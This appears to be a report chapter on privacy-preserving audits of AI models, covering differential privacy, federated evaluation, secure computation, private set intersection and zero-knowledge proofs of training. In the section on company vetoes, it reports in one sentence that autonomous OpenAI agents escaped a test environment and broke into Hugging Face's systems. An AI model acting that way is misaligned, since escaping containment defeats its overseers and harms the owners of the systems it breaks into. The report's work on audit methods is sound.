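A later project applied the method to training data. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, hosted a private collection of more than 200,000 documents, and an outside evaluator used PySyft to check whether it contained information about three biological agents. The agents were relatively harmless stand-ins for dangerous pathogens: a soil bacterium, the influenza virus and the respiratory virus RSV. The evaluator's code ranked documents by keyword, giving more weight to words that were rare in the rest of the collection.

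The UK AI Safety Institute had supplied some of the documents, so the team knew which ones the search should find. For the soil bacterium, the search found 79% of them, and 79% of what it returned was relevant. For influenza, it found 57%, and only 21% of what it returned was relevant. For RSV, the figures were 60% and 11%.

In an ordinary audit, nobody would have this answer key. EleutherAI inspected the roughly 60 flagged documents itself and gave the evaluator only a summary. With only that summary, an evaluator would struggle to tell a good search from a bad one. EleutherAI advises evaluators to measure how well their method works before running it remotely. It also suggests that a developer could release a small sample of documents so that the evaluator can see what went wrong, though this would give up some secrecy.

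The method has also been used outside AI audits. Beers and Toner mention a trial programme for researchers at Reddit and joint analyses by the national statistical agencies of the United States, Canada and Italy.

### How much noise an answer carries

Even when the raw data stays on the server, exact answers to an auditor's questions can reveal information about individuals. Suppose an auditor asks how many patients the triage model ranked as low urgency on a certain night, and the answer is 31. The auditor then asks for the same count excluding 54-year-old men with back pain, and the answer is 30. If only one such man came in that night, the auditor now knows that the model ranked him as low urgency. Someone reviewing each question separately might see nothing wrong with either.

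Noise blocks this trick. Under the Laplace mechanism, the noise in a count has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{2}}{\varepsilon},$$

which is about 2.8 at ε = 0.5. The difference between two such answers has a standard deviation of 4, so a true difference of 1 barely shows.

The noise distorts error rates more in smaller groups. If the auditor knows that a group has $n$ people, the noise moves its error rate by about $\sigma/n$, which is about 0.6 percentage points for a group of 500 and about 14 points for a group of 20. If the model made one error among those 20 people, the noisy error count would be negative about 30% of the time.

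Audit results also contain sampling error, because chance affects which patients end up in a sample. For a true error rate of 3%, sampling error moves the observed rate by about 0.8 percentage points in a group of 500, slightly more than the privacy noise does. In a group of 20,000, sampling error moves it by 0.12 points and the noise by only 0.014. The noise shrinks in proportion to the group's size, while sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the size, so in large groups the privacy protection adds almost no further error.

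### Noisy confusion matrices

Zaccour and colleagues tested this on the parole and insurance datasets they had used for synthetic data. Their auditor received a confusion matrix for each of two racial groups, which counted the people the model flagged correctly, flagged wrongly, cleared correctly and cleared wrongly. Each person falls into exactly one of the eight cells, so one record can change only one count, and releasing all eight counts uses a single ε.

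They found that with more than 5,000 records, an ε as low as 0.05 could give reliable estimates, while with 1,000 records the auditor needed about 0.5. By reliable they mean that the auditor was very unlikely to miss a disparity, see one that did not exist, or get its direction wrong. A stricter measure is the share of noisy estimates that fell inside the 95% interval from the full real data. For the models with large disparities, the shares were:

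| Data | Records | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole | 7,750 | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Parole | 5,000 | 45% | 97% | 99% |
| Parole | 1,000 | 12% | 41% | 52% |
| Insurance | 66,525 | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| Insurance | 5,000 | 10% | 44% | 46% |
| Insurance | 1,000 | 4% | 8% | 20% |

With all the records and ε = 0.5, every estimate was inside the interval, compared with fewer than 1% of the estimates from synthetic data. With 5,000 insurance records, doubling ε from 0.5 to 1 barely increased the share inside the interval, so most of the remaining misses must come from the small sample rather than the noise added for privacy.

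At ε = 0.05 the noise does matter. It has a standard deviation of 28, and a random sample of 5,000 insurance records contains only about 1,000 people from the smaller racial group. If around 380 of them have public insurance, the noise moves that group's true positive rate by about 7 points. This would not hide a very large disparity, but it could easily hide a modest one, so the threshold of 5,000 records looks optimistic for a model with small or moderate disparities. (The paper prints identical low-disparity shares for 5,000 and 1,000 records, so one set is probably a copying error.)

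Zaccour and colleagues also cite Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2022), who studied audits in which platforms give outside researchers access. They concluded that differential privacy does not greatly reduce an auditor's statistical confidence if the sample grows to compensate and the groups are equally represented. The second condition is hard to meet for small minorities. Even with good data, Zaccour and colleagues think an auditor needs at least several hundred people per group, and comparisons that combine race, sex and age quickly produce groups smaller than that.

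Simple counts can still serve as legal evidence. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only confusion matrices to examine the Dutch tax administration's algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud. The Institute could not query the model or see the data behind the predictions, but its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

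Zaccour and colleagues nevertheless call such aggregates "insufficient from an accountability perspective". A confusion matrix can show that a model treats two groups differently, but an auditor can't use it to find out why, or to examine a group it doesn't cover. In their plain-language summary, *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) argue that organisations should publish aggregate statistics as a minimum, in addition to giving auditors access to individual records. They see remote analysis as a compromise between the two, since it lets auditors choose their own questions.

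### Every follow-up question costs

The privacy budget limits the auditor's freedom to choose questions. Suppose the triage company allows a total ε of 1 for its log, which includes 20,000 seriously ill women, and the auditor uses half of the remaining budget on each question.

The auditor first compares women and men at ε = 0.5 and finds error rates of 3% for women and 1% for men, with negligible noise. To check whether one hospital is responsible, the auditor splits the counts among five hospitals at ε = 0.25. With 4,000 women at each hospital, the noise moves a rate by about 0.14 points, and the gap is about the same at all five. The auditor then checks whether a particular diagnosis is responsible by splitting each hospital's patients among 20 diagnoses at ε = 0.125. If the diagnoses are equally common, each group has 200 women, and the noise moves its rate by 5.7 points. That is larger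 than the 2-point gap the auditor is looking for, and only an eighth of the budget is left.

If the auditor had used the whole budget on the most detailed table at the start, the noise would have been about 0.7 points in each group, and the auditor could have added up the cells for the broader comparisons. Each patient appears in only one cell, so the finer table needs no more of the budget than the coarse one. But the auditor would have had to know in advance that hospital and diagnosis matter. Investigators rarely know this kind of thing at the start, because the answer to one question usually suggests the next.

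One way to get more answers from a privacy budget is to use a relaxed form of differential privacy, which accepts a tiny probability, called δ, that the guarantee fails. The noise then grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. Reusing an answer uses no additional budget, so the pilot's first researcher saved budget by gathering statistics for the others. Testing code on mock data also avoids wasting budget on programs that crash.

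This leaves open how large the budget should be and who gets to use it. In the pilot, the data owners set the budget. Auditors can combine the answers they receive, so a company needs a single budget for all of them if the privacy guarantee is to hold. Each auditor's questions then leave less of the budget for the next. When it runs out, the company can either stop answering or raise the limit, which weakens the guarantee for the people in the data. Zaccour and colleagues ask that auditors at least be told the ε and the sample size, so they can judge how reliable an answer is.

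### The company's veto

Beers and Toner note that in deployments up to 2025, the model's owner could approve or deny every question. The owner also chose which records and columns to load. This is a problem even when the owner acts in good faith, because a cautious legal department would probably approve a question about average error rates but balk at one about the week after a faulty update.

A recent investigation shows how narrow agreed questions can be, although it took place on site and not through PySyft. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that this was the only external investigation. The researchers could pursue only seven questions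 agreed in advance, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. A fixed list is especially awkward after an incident, because nobody yet knows which questions to ask.

Goyal and colleagues also ran simulated audits on small classifiers they had trained. When the auditor estimated the gap between two groups, across 1,650 classifiers, the number of queries and the auditor's computing power mattered more than access to the model's internals. Access to the internals was decisive when the auditor had to detect whether a developer had swapped one response for another, across a separate 1,500 classifiers. A company that withholds its model's internals may therefore hardly hinder a fairness audit if it allows many queries, but limiting queries can ruin the audit.

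Auditors can avoid the veto by working from outside. In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues collected search results for many occupations and tested the rankings for gender and racial bias. They chose their own question but had to infer each candidate's gender and race, and errors in those labels can distort the result.

Advocates of remote audits point out that companies had a veto long before PySyft. A company that hosts auditors on site decides who may come and when, and one that offers a fixed interface can reject a new question because it would cost too much to build. Beers and Toner argue that with flexible remote queries, companies can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing. This is a good answer to a company that would like to help but worries about leaks. It is unlikely to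 move a company that doesn't want the answer known, since without a legal duty to cooperate it can refuse without an excuse. When the initiative began, New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2022), was already asking whether it could work without the biggest platforms. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025) still described a global research network as a hope for future phases.

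Beers and Toner therefore want legislation as a backstop. They cite a proposed US law, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require social media companies to share internal information with researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives vetted researchers a right to data from the largest platforms. Zaccour and colleagues note that a platform must justify any restriction and cannot refuse on commercial grounds alone.

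*The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2025) compared X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta and found a growing mismatch between what the Act requires and the access the platforms provide. Experts at a March 2026 workshop reported by the Open Data Institute concluded that existing and emerging laws do not sufficiently support the main ways people get data for public-benefit work.

Automatic approval could weaken the company's veto without a court case for each question. If a regulator wrote the policy, any program that stayed within the budget and passed the code scan would run, even if the company objected to the question. In the designs so far, however, the data owner writes the policy, so the company still decides what to allow by setting the rules for all questions in advance.

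Even when a company no longer controls the questions, it still supplies the data. OpenMined says that in its simplest set-up the auditor must trust that the records are genuine, and it proposes more elaborate set-ups that add verification. EleutherAI also lists the honesty of results as a problem for future work. Until such checks exist, the best protection is a second source that the company does not control. For the triage model, that source is the hospitals, which have their own records of who came in and what happened to them.

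## Federated and encrypted computation across several data holders

Hospitals can check the triage company's figures against their own records, but a single hospital sees too few seriously ill patients to measure a 2% error rate well. The law may also forbid it from sending patient files to the others. An auditor who wants a result covering all the hospitals can either run the analysis at each one or have them disguise their numbers before combining them.

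### A round of federated learning

Google introduced federated learning in 2016 as a way to train models without moving the data, and has used it to predict the next word on phone keyboards. Horst, Loustalot and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure in *Federated learning*. A central server sends the current model to each participant. Each participant trains its copy on its own records and sends back the changed weights, the numbers that determine what the model does. The server averages these weights into a new shared model and sends it out for testing, and then the next round begins.

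Clients with more records usually count for more. If client $k$ has $n_k$ of the $n$ records and returns the weights $w_k$, the new weights are

$$w = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k.$$

If a hospital with 3,000 patients returns 0.8 for some weight and a hospital with 1,000 returns 0.4, the new value is 0.7.

Federated training leaves records with their holders, but the shared model weights can reveal them. Suppose a simple model calculates the probability $p$ of serious illness from a patient's measurements $x$, using weights $w$ and a constant $b$. A hospital trains it for one step on a single patient whose true outcome is $y$. Standard (logistic) training changes $w$ by a multiple of $(p-y)x$ and $b$ by the same multiple of $(p-y)$. Anyone who sees both changes can divide the change in $w$ by the change in $b$ to get $x$, the patient's exact measurements. Training on thousands of patients combines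 their contributions, which makes recovery much harder, though not always impossible. Data holders can protect records strongly by adding noise to their updates, but Horst and colleagues warn that this can significantly reduce the model's accuracy.

### One finished model at many hospitals

An audit usually concerns a model that already exists, so it requires no training. In federated evaluation, each site receives the finished model, runs it on its own records and returns only the scores. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023) describe a platform they built for this in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*. They consider federated evaluation much less risky for patients than federated training, because scores generally contain orders of magnitude less information than weight updates. A site can also run the test without a network connection, which makes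 it easier to see exactly what it will send out. Some of the risk moves to the developer, who has to give every site a copy of the model.

The platform's largest test was a competition between models that outline brain tumours on MRI scans. Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*. They evaluated 41 models on 2,625 cases from 32 institutions on six continents. The main score compares the region $\hat{Y}$ that the model marks with the region $Y$ that experts marked:

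$$\mathrm{DSC} = \frac{2\,|Y \cap \hat{Y}|}{|Y| + |\hat{Y}|}.$$

It is 1 when the two regions coincide and 0 when they don't overlap. Two human experts typically score about 0.83 against each other.

Most models did well at most sites, and the top-ranked model's median score was above 0.9 at the majority of them. But average scores dropped at several institutions, and the top-ranked model failed on individual cases even at institutions that had contributed training data. Scores varied far more between sites than between the best models at any given site, so a hospital with poor results could have expected little improvement from switching to another leading model.

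A pooled score would have hidden this. Suppose five hospitals each treated 4,000 seriously ill patients, and the triage model ranked 1% of them too low at four hospitals and 6% at the fifth. The pooled error rate would be 2%, as the company claims, even though the model ranked 240 patients too low at the fifth hospital.

An auditor can often see from site scores where a model fails, but can rarely tell why. Zenk and colleagues identified some causes by examining scans they held centrally. In some scans, the model had mistaken the signs of another disease for swelling around the tumour, and in others it had missed a small growth separate from the main one. They say that explaining failures across sites requires details of individual cases, which are often unavailable because of privacy rules.

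A low score can also mean that the site's labels are wrong. After the competition, 16 institutions shared 1,201 cases with the organisers, one of whom inspected them and found major labelling errors in 125, or about 10%. Removing these cases barely changed the results, but nobody could do the same check on cases that stayed private. Many sites had also started from outlines drawn by existing tumour models and then corrected them, which may have favoured similar models in the test. Each site could find some of its labelling errors by rechecking the cases on which a good model scores worst, since the lowest-scoring fifth contained 54% of the major errors.

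Running all 41 models on 100 patients took a manageable 86 hours on one graphics processor. Getting the software to work across the institutions took several weeks of emails and video calls, and technical problems still prevented five of them from running the full set of models.

### Grading incident reports in three countries

Incident reports are hard to share for the same reasons as hospital records. Swissmedic, which regulates medicines and medical devices in Switzerland, received about 5,500 reports of serious device incidents in 2023. Its staff use an AI tool called TRICIA to help decide which to handle first. TRICIA grades the severity of the harm, how often the device has had serious incidents, and whether someone could detect the fault before it hurts a patient. Its severity grades were right 81% of the time. Other regulators were interested, but TRICIA had been trained only on Swiss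 reports.

Horst and colleagues tested a federated version with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Danish Medicines Agency at a 2024 summit in Little Rock, Arkansas. All the reports were synthetic. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated five sets of 500 from a few handwritten examples, with each set covering one type of device, such as wearables or implants. Five clients from the three agencies each trained a medical language model on one set to predict severity, and a server combined the models' weights over three rounds. The joint model predicted severity correctly 49.0% of the time, compared with 41.3% for the best model trained by a single client, which used the reports about medical software.

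This is weak evidence of a benefit. Each client kept only about 100 reports for testing, so chance alone moves an accuracy near 41% by about 5 percentage points. There is also no comparison with a rule that always guesses the most common grade. Horst and colleagues attribute the modest accuracy to the small artificial dataset and short training, and say they aimed to show that a shared model can beat isolated ones. The trial does show that staff from three regulators could run the whole process together.

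It did not test what happens when clients disagree about what "severe" means, which is probably the harder problem. One language model wrote all the reports from similar instructions, so the clients had no real disagreement. Real agencies may well disagree. One might grade a report by the harm to the patient, and another by the chance that the incident will happen again. Averaging weights trained towards these different goals could produce a model that serves neither agency well. Horst and colleagues see more promise in the EU, where all member states use the same reporting form. They also warn that a participant could poison the shared model with bad data, or repeatedly skip training and still benefit from everyone else's work.

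Even a perfect federated TRICIA would only grade reports. If the same insulin pump failed in Bern and in Copenhagen, TRICIA might rate both incidents as severe, but neither agency would learn about the other's report. The shared model consists of averaged weights, which nobody can search for a device, a batch number or a patient. Linking the two failures would take a separate system that compares identifiers across borders, which the trial did not include.

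### Adding numbers that nobody sees

The hospitals can compute a simple total without a model. Secure multiparty computation often relies on secret sharing, in which each party splits its number into random pieces and gives them to different parties.

Suppose the triage model ranked 12 patients too low at hospital A, 7 at hospital B and 21 at hospital C. The hospitals want the total without showing each other these figures. They agree to keep only the last two digits of every sum, so that 140 becomes 40. Each hospital picks two random numbers below 100 and chooses a third so that all three add up to its own figure. It keeps one of these three numbers, called shares, and sends one to each of the other two hospitals.

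| Figure to hide | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12 | 45 | 80 | 87 |
| B: 7 | 33 | 20 | 54 |
| C: 21 | 62 | 4 | 55 |
| Last two digits of the column sum | 40 | 4 | 96 |

Each hospital announces only its column sum. The sums add up to 140, which is 40 modulo 100, the correct total. Before the announcement, B has seen an 80 from A and a 4 from C, but it learns nothing from them because the missing shares could make A's figure anything from 0 to 99.

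The total can still reveal a participant's figure. If A and B share their figures, they can subtract them from 40 and find that C had 21. This is possible however the total is calculated, so small groups also need added noise or more participants. Rival companies could use the same method to total their incident counts.

Addition is fast because each party can add the shares it holds without communicating with the others. Multiplication is slower because the product of two hidden numbers, $(a_1+a_2+a_3)(b_1+b_2+b_3)$, contains terms such as $a_1b_2$ whose factors are held by different parties, so they have to exchange messages. A neural network needs a huge number of multiplications. Protocols that assume all or most parties follow the rules are also faster than those that remain secure even if all but one party cheats.

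The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Privacy Preserved Data Sharing for Evidence Based Policy Decisions* describes a demonstration on government human-services records using a platform called Jana, whose servers compute on secret shares and never hold the data in readable form.

### Matching predictions with demographic data

Sometimes a single record is split between organisations. A company may know whom its model got wrong but not their ethnicity, which a census bureau has on record. Lazovich (2024) notes in *Measuring Demographic Disparities with Groupwise Private Set Intersection* that agencies often cannot share such data directly for legal, policy and ethical reasons.

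Google's *Private Join and Compute* (2019) is software for two parties, one with a list of people and the other with a list of people and a number for each. The party with the numbers learns how many people are on both lists and the sum of their numbers, but not who those people are. In Google's example, the first list contains Sam, Ada, Ruby and Brendan, and the second gives Ruby 10, Ada 30, Alexander 5 and Mika 35. The result is two people and a sum of 40.

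Matching works through double encryption. If the bureau has a secret key $a$ and the company a secret key $b$, each can encrypt an identifier $x$ by raising it to the power of its key and keeping the remainder after division by a large prime. The order makes no difference:

$$(x^a)^b = (x^b)^a.$$

The bureau encrypts its list and sends it to the company, which encrypts it again, shuffles it and returns it. The company also sends its own list, encrypted once, with a separately encrypted number attached to each entry. The bureau encrypts the entries on that list a second time and can then see which entries match across the two lists, but not which people they stand for. The numbers are homomorphically encrypted, so the bureau can add up those attached to matching entries without reading them. It returns the encrypted sum, which only the company can decrypt.

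xD's *Demonstrating privacy-preserving model auditing* (2025), from a team at the US Census Bureau, shows how this becomes a bias audit. The model's owner attaches a 1 to each person the model judged correctly and a 0 to everyone else. If $N$ people are on both lists and the sum is $K$, the model's accuracy for that group is $K/N$. Running the protocol once for each demographic group gives the disparities. The triage company could get its error rate in the same way, by entering only seriously ill patients and attaching a 1 to those whom the model ranked too low.

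The demonstration used public data. According to xD's *Privacy-preserving model auditing demo* (2025), much of the work went into making the software run and communicate on the government's cloud. The team hopes the Census Bureau will one day measure disparities as a service for trusted partners.

Companies can also ask their users for data. Partnership on AI's *Eyes Off My Data* examines Apple's use of noisy statistics from many users to assess algorithmic bias. Users choose whether to take part, and Apple tells them what they will share and keeps the data for at most 90 days.

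Private Join and Compute adds no noise, so its answers are exact even for small groups. That precision is useful to an auditor but puts the people on the lists at risk. The model's owner could attach 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on to the people on its list, instead of zeros and ones. A sum of 5 can only be 4 + 1, so it would show that the first and third people belong to the ethnic group and the others on the list do not. One run would reveal this for as many people as the size of the numbers allows.

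Google acknowledges that unusual values, small overlaps and repeated runs can expose individuals. It suggests removing outliers, refusing to answer when the overlap is small, and adding differential privacy, but the published library does none of this. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Guo, Han and colleagues (2022) attacked related protocols that reveal only how many people are on both lists. In a contact-tracing example, their attack found about 26 tokens belonging to infected patients in 135 runs. Falzon and Tang's *Learning from Functionality Outputs* examines what the sums themselves reveal.

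Google's version also assumes that both sides follow the protocol. In *Two-Sided Malicious Security for Private Intersection-Sum with Cardinality*, Miao, Patel and colleagues designed a stronger version that stays secure if a participant departs from it. A participant can still follow the protocol and lie about its data. A company that wanted to look fair could attach a 1 to every member of a minority group it could identify, and the bureau would add up false numbers.

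### Tying an audit to the original data

*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, a system that prevents a party from training a model on one dataset and using a cleaner one for the audit without being detected.

Suppose several hospitals train a triage model together by secure multiparty computation. Each hospital first commits to its records, and the servers check that the data entering the calculation match the commitments. The servers then train the model, commit to it and sign a receipt that links it to the data. Whenever the model ranks a patient, the servers extend the receipt with commitments to the patient's details and the ranking, and the hospital that requested the ranking keeps the receipt. In the researchers' tests, a receipt was 720 bytes regardless of the model's size.

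After an incident, the hospital submits the receipt, the patient's details and the ranking. The model's owner submits the model, and the hospitals that supplied training data submit their records, all as secret shares. If anything differs from the receipt, the audit stops and the servers running it identify the party at fault. If everything matches, the servers can test whether small changes to the patient's details would have changed the ranking, or identify which training records most influenced the ranking.

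Arc can therefore support some event claims, unlike the other methods in this section. In the case of the man with back pain, it could prove which details the model received, which version of the model was used and how it ranked him. But like any commitment, the receipt could not prove that the nurse typed the right blood pressure.

The obvious way to check the data would be to hash them again inside the encrypted calculation, but hashing is very slow there. Arc instead treats the data $x_1, \dots, x_d$ as the coefficients of a polynomial,

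$$g(z) = x_1 z + x_2 z^2 + \dots + x_d z^d,$$

and the data holder commits to this polynomial. At the audit, the parties pick a random number $\beta$ and calculate $g(\beta)$ from the shares, which takes only addition and multiplication by known numbers. The data holder must then prove that the committed polynomial has the same value at $\beta$. (A random mask hides the value itself.)

For example, suppose a hospital committed to the data 3, 5, 2 and later submits 3, 6, 2. With $\beta = 4$, and taking remainders after division by 101, the original data give 18 and the altered data give 34. Two different polynomials of this kind can agree at no more than $d$ points. Arc chooses $\beta$ from nearly $10^{76}$ possibilities, so even with 85 million numbers, altered data have practically no chance of passing the check.

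The checks add little to the cost of encrypted training. These are the times for one pass through the training data, with three servers on a fast local network that all follow the protocol:

| Model | Parameters | Encrypted training | Arc's checks | Checks by hashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income prediction | 3,000 | 119 seconds | 5 seconds | 9 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 431,000 | 2 hours | 1.3 minutes | 2.9 hours |
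| Small photographs | 3.9 million | 15 hours | 4.1 minutes | 9.8 hours |
| BERT language model | 85 million | 5.4 days | 11 minutes | 1.1 days |

The training itself is the obstacle. The 5.4-day figure is partly extrapolated and covers only 2,500 examples and a model that is tiny by current standards. Protecting against servers that break the rules takes longer, and Lycklama and colleagues did not attempt it for BERT over long-distance connections because it was beyond the state of the art. Once the model is in use, Arc's checks take from a few seconds to a few minutes per prediction, at least ten times as long as the encrypted prediction itself. An emergency department might not accept the longer delays.

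Later work has mostly looked for guarantees that are narrower or take less computation. *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (2025) describes a method, aimed at linear models, in which servers update their commitments during the calculation so that the others can identify one that cheats. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes two systems that check by sampling. IMMACULATE verifies a random selection of a model's responses, and Priveri hides test inputs among the real ones to detect a provider that has swapped the model.

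Sampling takes far less work than checking everything, and it works well for claims about requests as a whole. If a provider uses the wrong model for 1% of requests, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance ($1 - 0.99^{300}$) of catching it. But if the provider tampered with a single response among a million, the same 300 checks would have only a 0.03% chance of including it.

None of these checks can catch a hospital that commits to false records from the start. One test, described in *A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* (2025), retrains the model without each party's data in turn and flags a party if the model improves markedly without its data. The test misses data that plant a specific fault but leave overall performance almost unchanged. Arc can also estimate how much each party's data contributed to a suspicious prediction, which may reveal such a fault after it has done harm.

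Most companies also train their models alone, on data they can read, so there is no group of servers with at least one honest member to guarantee that the calculation is correct. Arc can handle this case only if the company supplies a cryptographic proof that it trained the model on the data it committed to.

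## Zero-knowledge proofs about training data

When a company trains a model alone, outsiders usually have to trust what it says about the training data. The triage company might say that its million visits came from hospitals that had agreed to their use, that half were visits by women, and that none came from a psychiatric ward. With a zero-knowledge proof, it could convince an auditor of all this without revealing any records or model weights.

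The company would have to prove that the model's weights came from one committed dataset through a stated training procedure. It would also have to prove that this same dataset has some property, such as a minimum share of women, or lacks something, such as records from a certain hospital. The auditor needs the first proof to know that the company didn't train on a different dataset, and the second to know whether the data were acceptable.

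### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud introduced the term proof-of-training-data in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The term covers any protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights. They wanted regulators to be able to check how much data and computing power went into a model, and whether the trainer had used particular harmful sources. They looked for checks that fit the way developers already train large models. Their definition does not require the data to stay secret.

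In one of these checks, the trainer commits to a random seed in advance. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the records, and a trainer who could choose it freely might try thousands until one gave a convenient result. Another check relies on the tendency of models to briefly overfit, predicting a record better just after training on it than they will later. If the trainer claims that certain records were used at step 5,000, a verifier can look for this effect in a copy of the model saved soon afterwards. In experiments, the checks caught a wide variety of attacks, including all the known ones on proof-of-learning, an older approach to showing that a training run took place.

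### Guessing from the finished model

Without the company's help, an auditor has to work from the finished model. The auditor can run a membership inference attack on it, which predicts whether a given record was in the training data. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis from Delft, explains that this is poor evidence because the attack's score means little unless the auditor knows how often it is just as high for records outside the training data.

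Suppose an attack correctly flags 90% of the records a model was trained on and wrongly flags 1% of all others. A hospital runs it on 100,000 patient records, 100 of which a company secretly used to train the model. The attack flags 90 of those 100 and 999 of the other 99,900, so a flagged record has only about an 8% chance of having been in the training data.

The hospital could not rely on the 1% either. Sharma cites a proof by Zhang and colleagues that nobody can bound the rate of false alarms without a reference model trained on data that exclude the record in question. An outsider who doesn't know the training set cannot build such a model. Combining the scores of many records does not remove this problem, and that approach fails altogether if the suspect records differ from the comparison records in some other way, such as being more recent.

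Data owners can also plant hidden patterns in their records and later look for them in a model. This works only if they planted the patterns before the data leaked, and a thief may be able to remove them with further training.

### Checking a sum without seeing the numbers

A proof of training is stronger evidence, but the company has to produce it. Training consists mostly of multiplying numbers and adding the results, and many proof systems check such sums with the sumcheck protocol.

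Suppose a model multiplies the weights 3 and 5 by the measurements 2 and 4, and the company says the total is 26. The company has already committed to the weights and the measurements. It draws a straight line through each pair: $w(t) = 3 + 2t$ gives the first weight at $t = 0$ and the second at $t = 1$, and $x(t) = 2 + 2t$ does the same for the measurements. It then sends the auditor the product

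$$g(t) = w(t)\,x(t) = 6 + 10t + 4t^2.$$

The auditor checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 20 = 26$. To check that $g$ is the product of the two lines, the auditor picks a random value, say $t = 3$, and asks the company to open its commitments there. The opened values are $w(3) = 9$ and $x(3) = 8$, and their product equals $g(3) = 72$.

If the company had claimed 27, it would have needed to send a different curve, which could meet the true one at no more than two points. As in Arc's check of committed data, real systems choose $t$ from so many possibilities that a false curve has practically no chance of passing. For longer lists, the two sides repeat the procedure, halving the list each round, so a million products take 20 rounds. The basic version reveals values such as $w(3)$, which zero-knowledge versions hide with random masks. For functions that are hard to express as sums and products, the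 company proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

### Proving a whole training run

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, set out how to get from such sums to a complete run. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. For the triage company, the procedure would go like this:

1. The company builds a Merkle tree over its records, with each record's source and licence included. It hashes the starting weights and a manifest, which lists settings such as the learning rate, and lodges all three hashes with a notary before training starts.
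2. A random seed decides which records go into each batch. If the seed is public, the auditor can work out the positions. Otherwise the company proves that each record belongs to the tree without showing where it is.
3. For every step, the company proves that it updated the weights correctly.
4. It merges the step proofs until one remains. Each merged proof guarantees that the proofs below it were valid and that every step began with the weights the previous one had produced.
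5. The auditor checks the final proof against the lodged hashes and the hash of the released model.

In its simplest form, the update in the third step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, g_t,$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights, $\eta_t$ for the learning rate and $g_t$ for the gradient, which measures how the error on the batch changes with each weight. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1 becomes 0.3. The proof has to cover the calculation of $g_t$ from the hidden records as well as this subtraction.

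The same proof can enforce limits on how much of each category of data is used in training. The manifest sets these limits, and hidden counters record how many examples from each category have been used. In one test, a policy limited medical examples to 5% of each pass through the data, and an auditor could confirm compliance without seeing any of those examples. When the researchers changed the learning rate during a run, the proof failed.

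### What it costs

Proving every weight update in a large language model would be extremely slow, so the systems that work at this scale use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA freezes the original weights $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds to the original weights, giving $W + BA$. A 5,000 by 5,000 matrix has 25 million weights, while two thin matrices of rank 8 have 80,000 in total.

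*VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents what it calls the first system to prove complete LoRA steps, from running the model on a batch to updating the thin matrices. The system handles models with up to 13 billion parameters. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step at that size takes about 250 seconds on an A100 graphics processor. At that rate, proving 1,000 steps would take almost three days, and 10,000 steps about a month.

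Akgül and colleagues report proving times of 16.8 seconds per training step at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16, on a server with two to four graphics processors. Their main dataset has 200,000 examples, so one pass in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps, or about 15 hours of proving at rank 8. The auditor can check the final proof on a laptop in about 0.2 seconds. This suits audits well because the company making the claim does nearly all the computation.

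The calculation being proved also differs slightly from ordinary training. Graphics processors work with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of significant digits, while these proof systems need whole numbers, so the proof systems scale every value up and round it. In Akgül and colleagues' tests, this and other approximations raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2% to 3%. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* puts the rounding error of current tools at up to one part in a thousand, and advises auditors to check that the error is small enough for the rule they are enforcing.

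A more serious limit is that a fine-tuning proof does not cover how the base model was trained. If the triage company had built on a language model that already contained leaked patient records, a flawless proof of its own fine-tuning would not reveal them.

### Skipping the training steps

Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, avoid most of this cost by not proving the training steps at all. A trusted authority such as a hospital puts its dataset in a hash tree, adds a description such as "women over 65 with cancer", and signs the root and the description together. The company fine-tunes a model and subtracts the old weights from the new ones to get the differences $\Delta W$. It uses its commitments to the signature and the description to derive a list of random-looking numbers $v$ for each layer, and calculates

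$$B = \sum_k \Delta W_k\, v_k.$$

The company then proves that the signature is genuine, that it derived $v$ correctly, that $B$ is the right sum, and that $\Delta W$ is the difference between the two models. It also ties the proof to one question and the model's answer. The researchers tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on 800 biomedical questions. Generating the proof for 32 layers took 1.5 seconds on a laptop, and checking it took 1.1 seconds.

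The company's proof does not statistically guarantee that the model needed exposure to the claimed data to reach its state, although Namazi and colleagues say it does.

 

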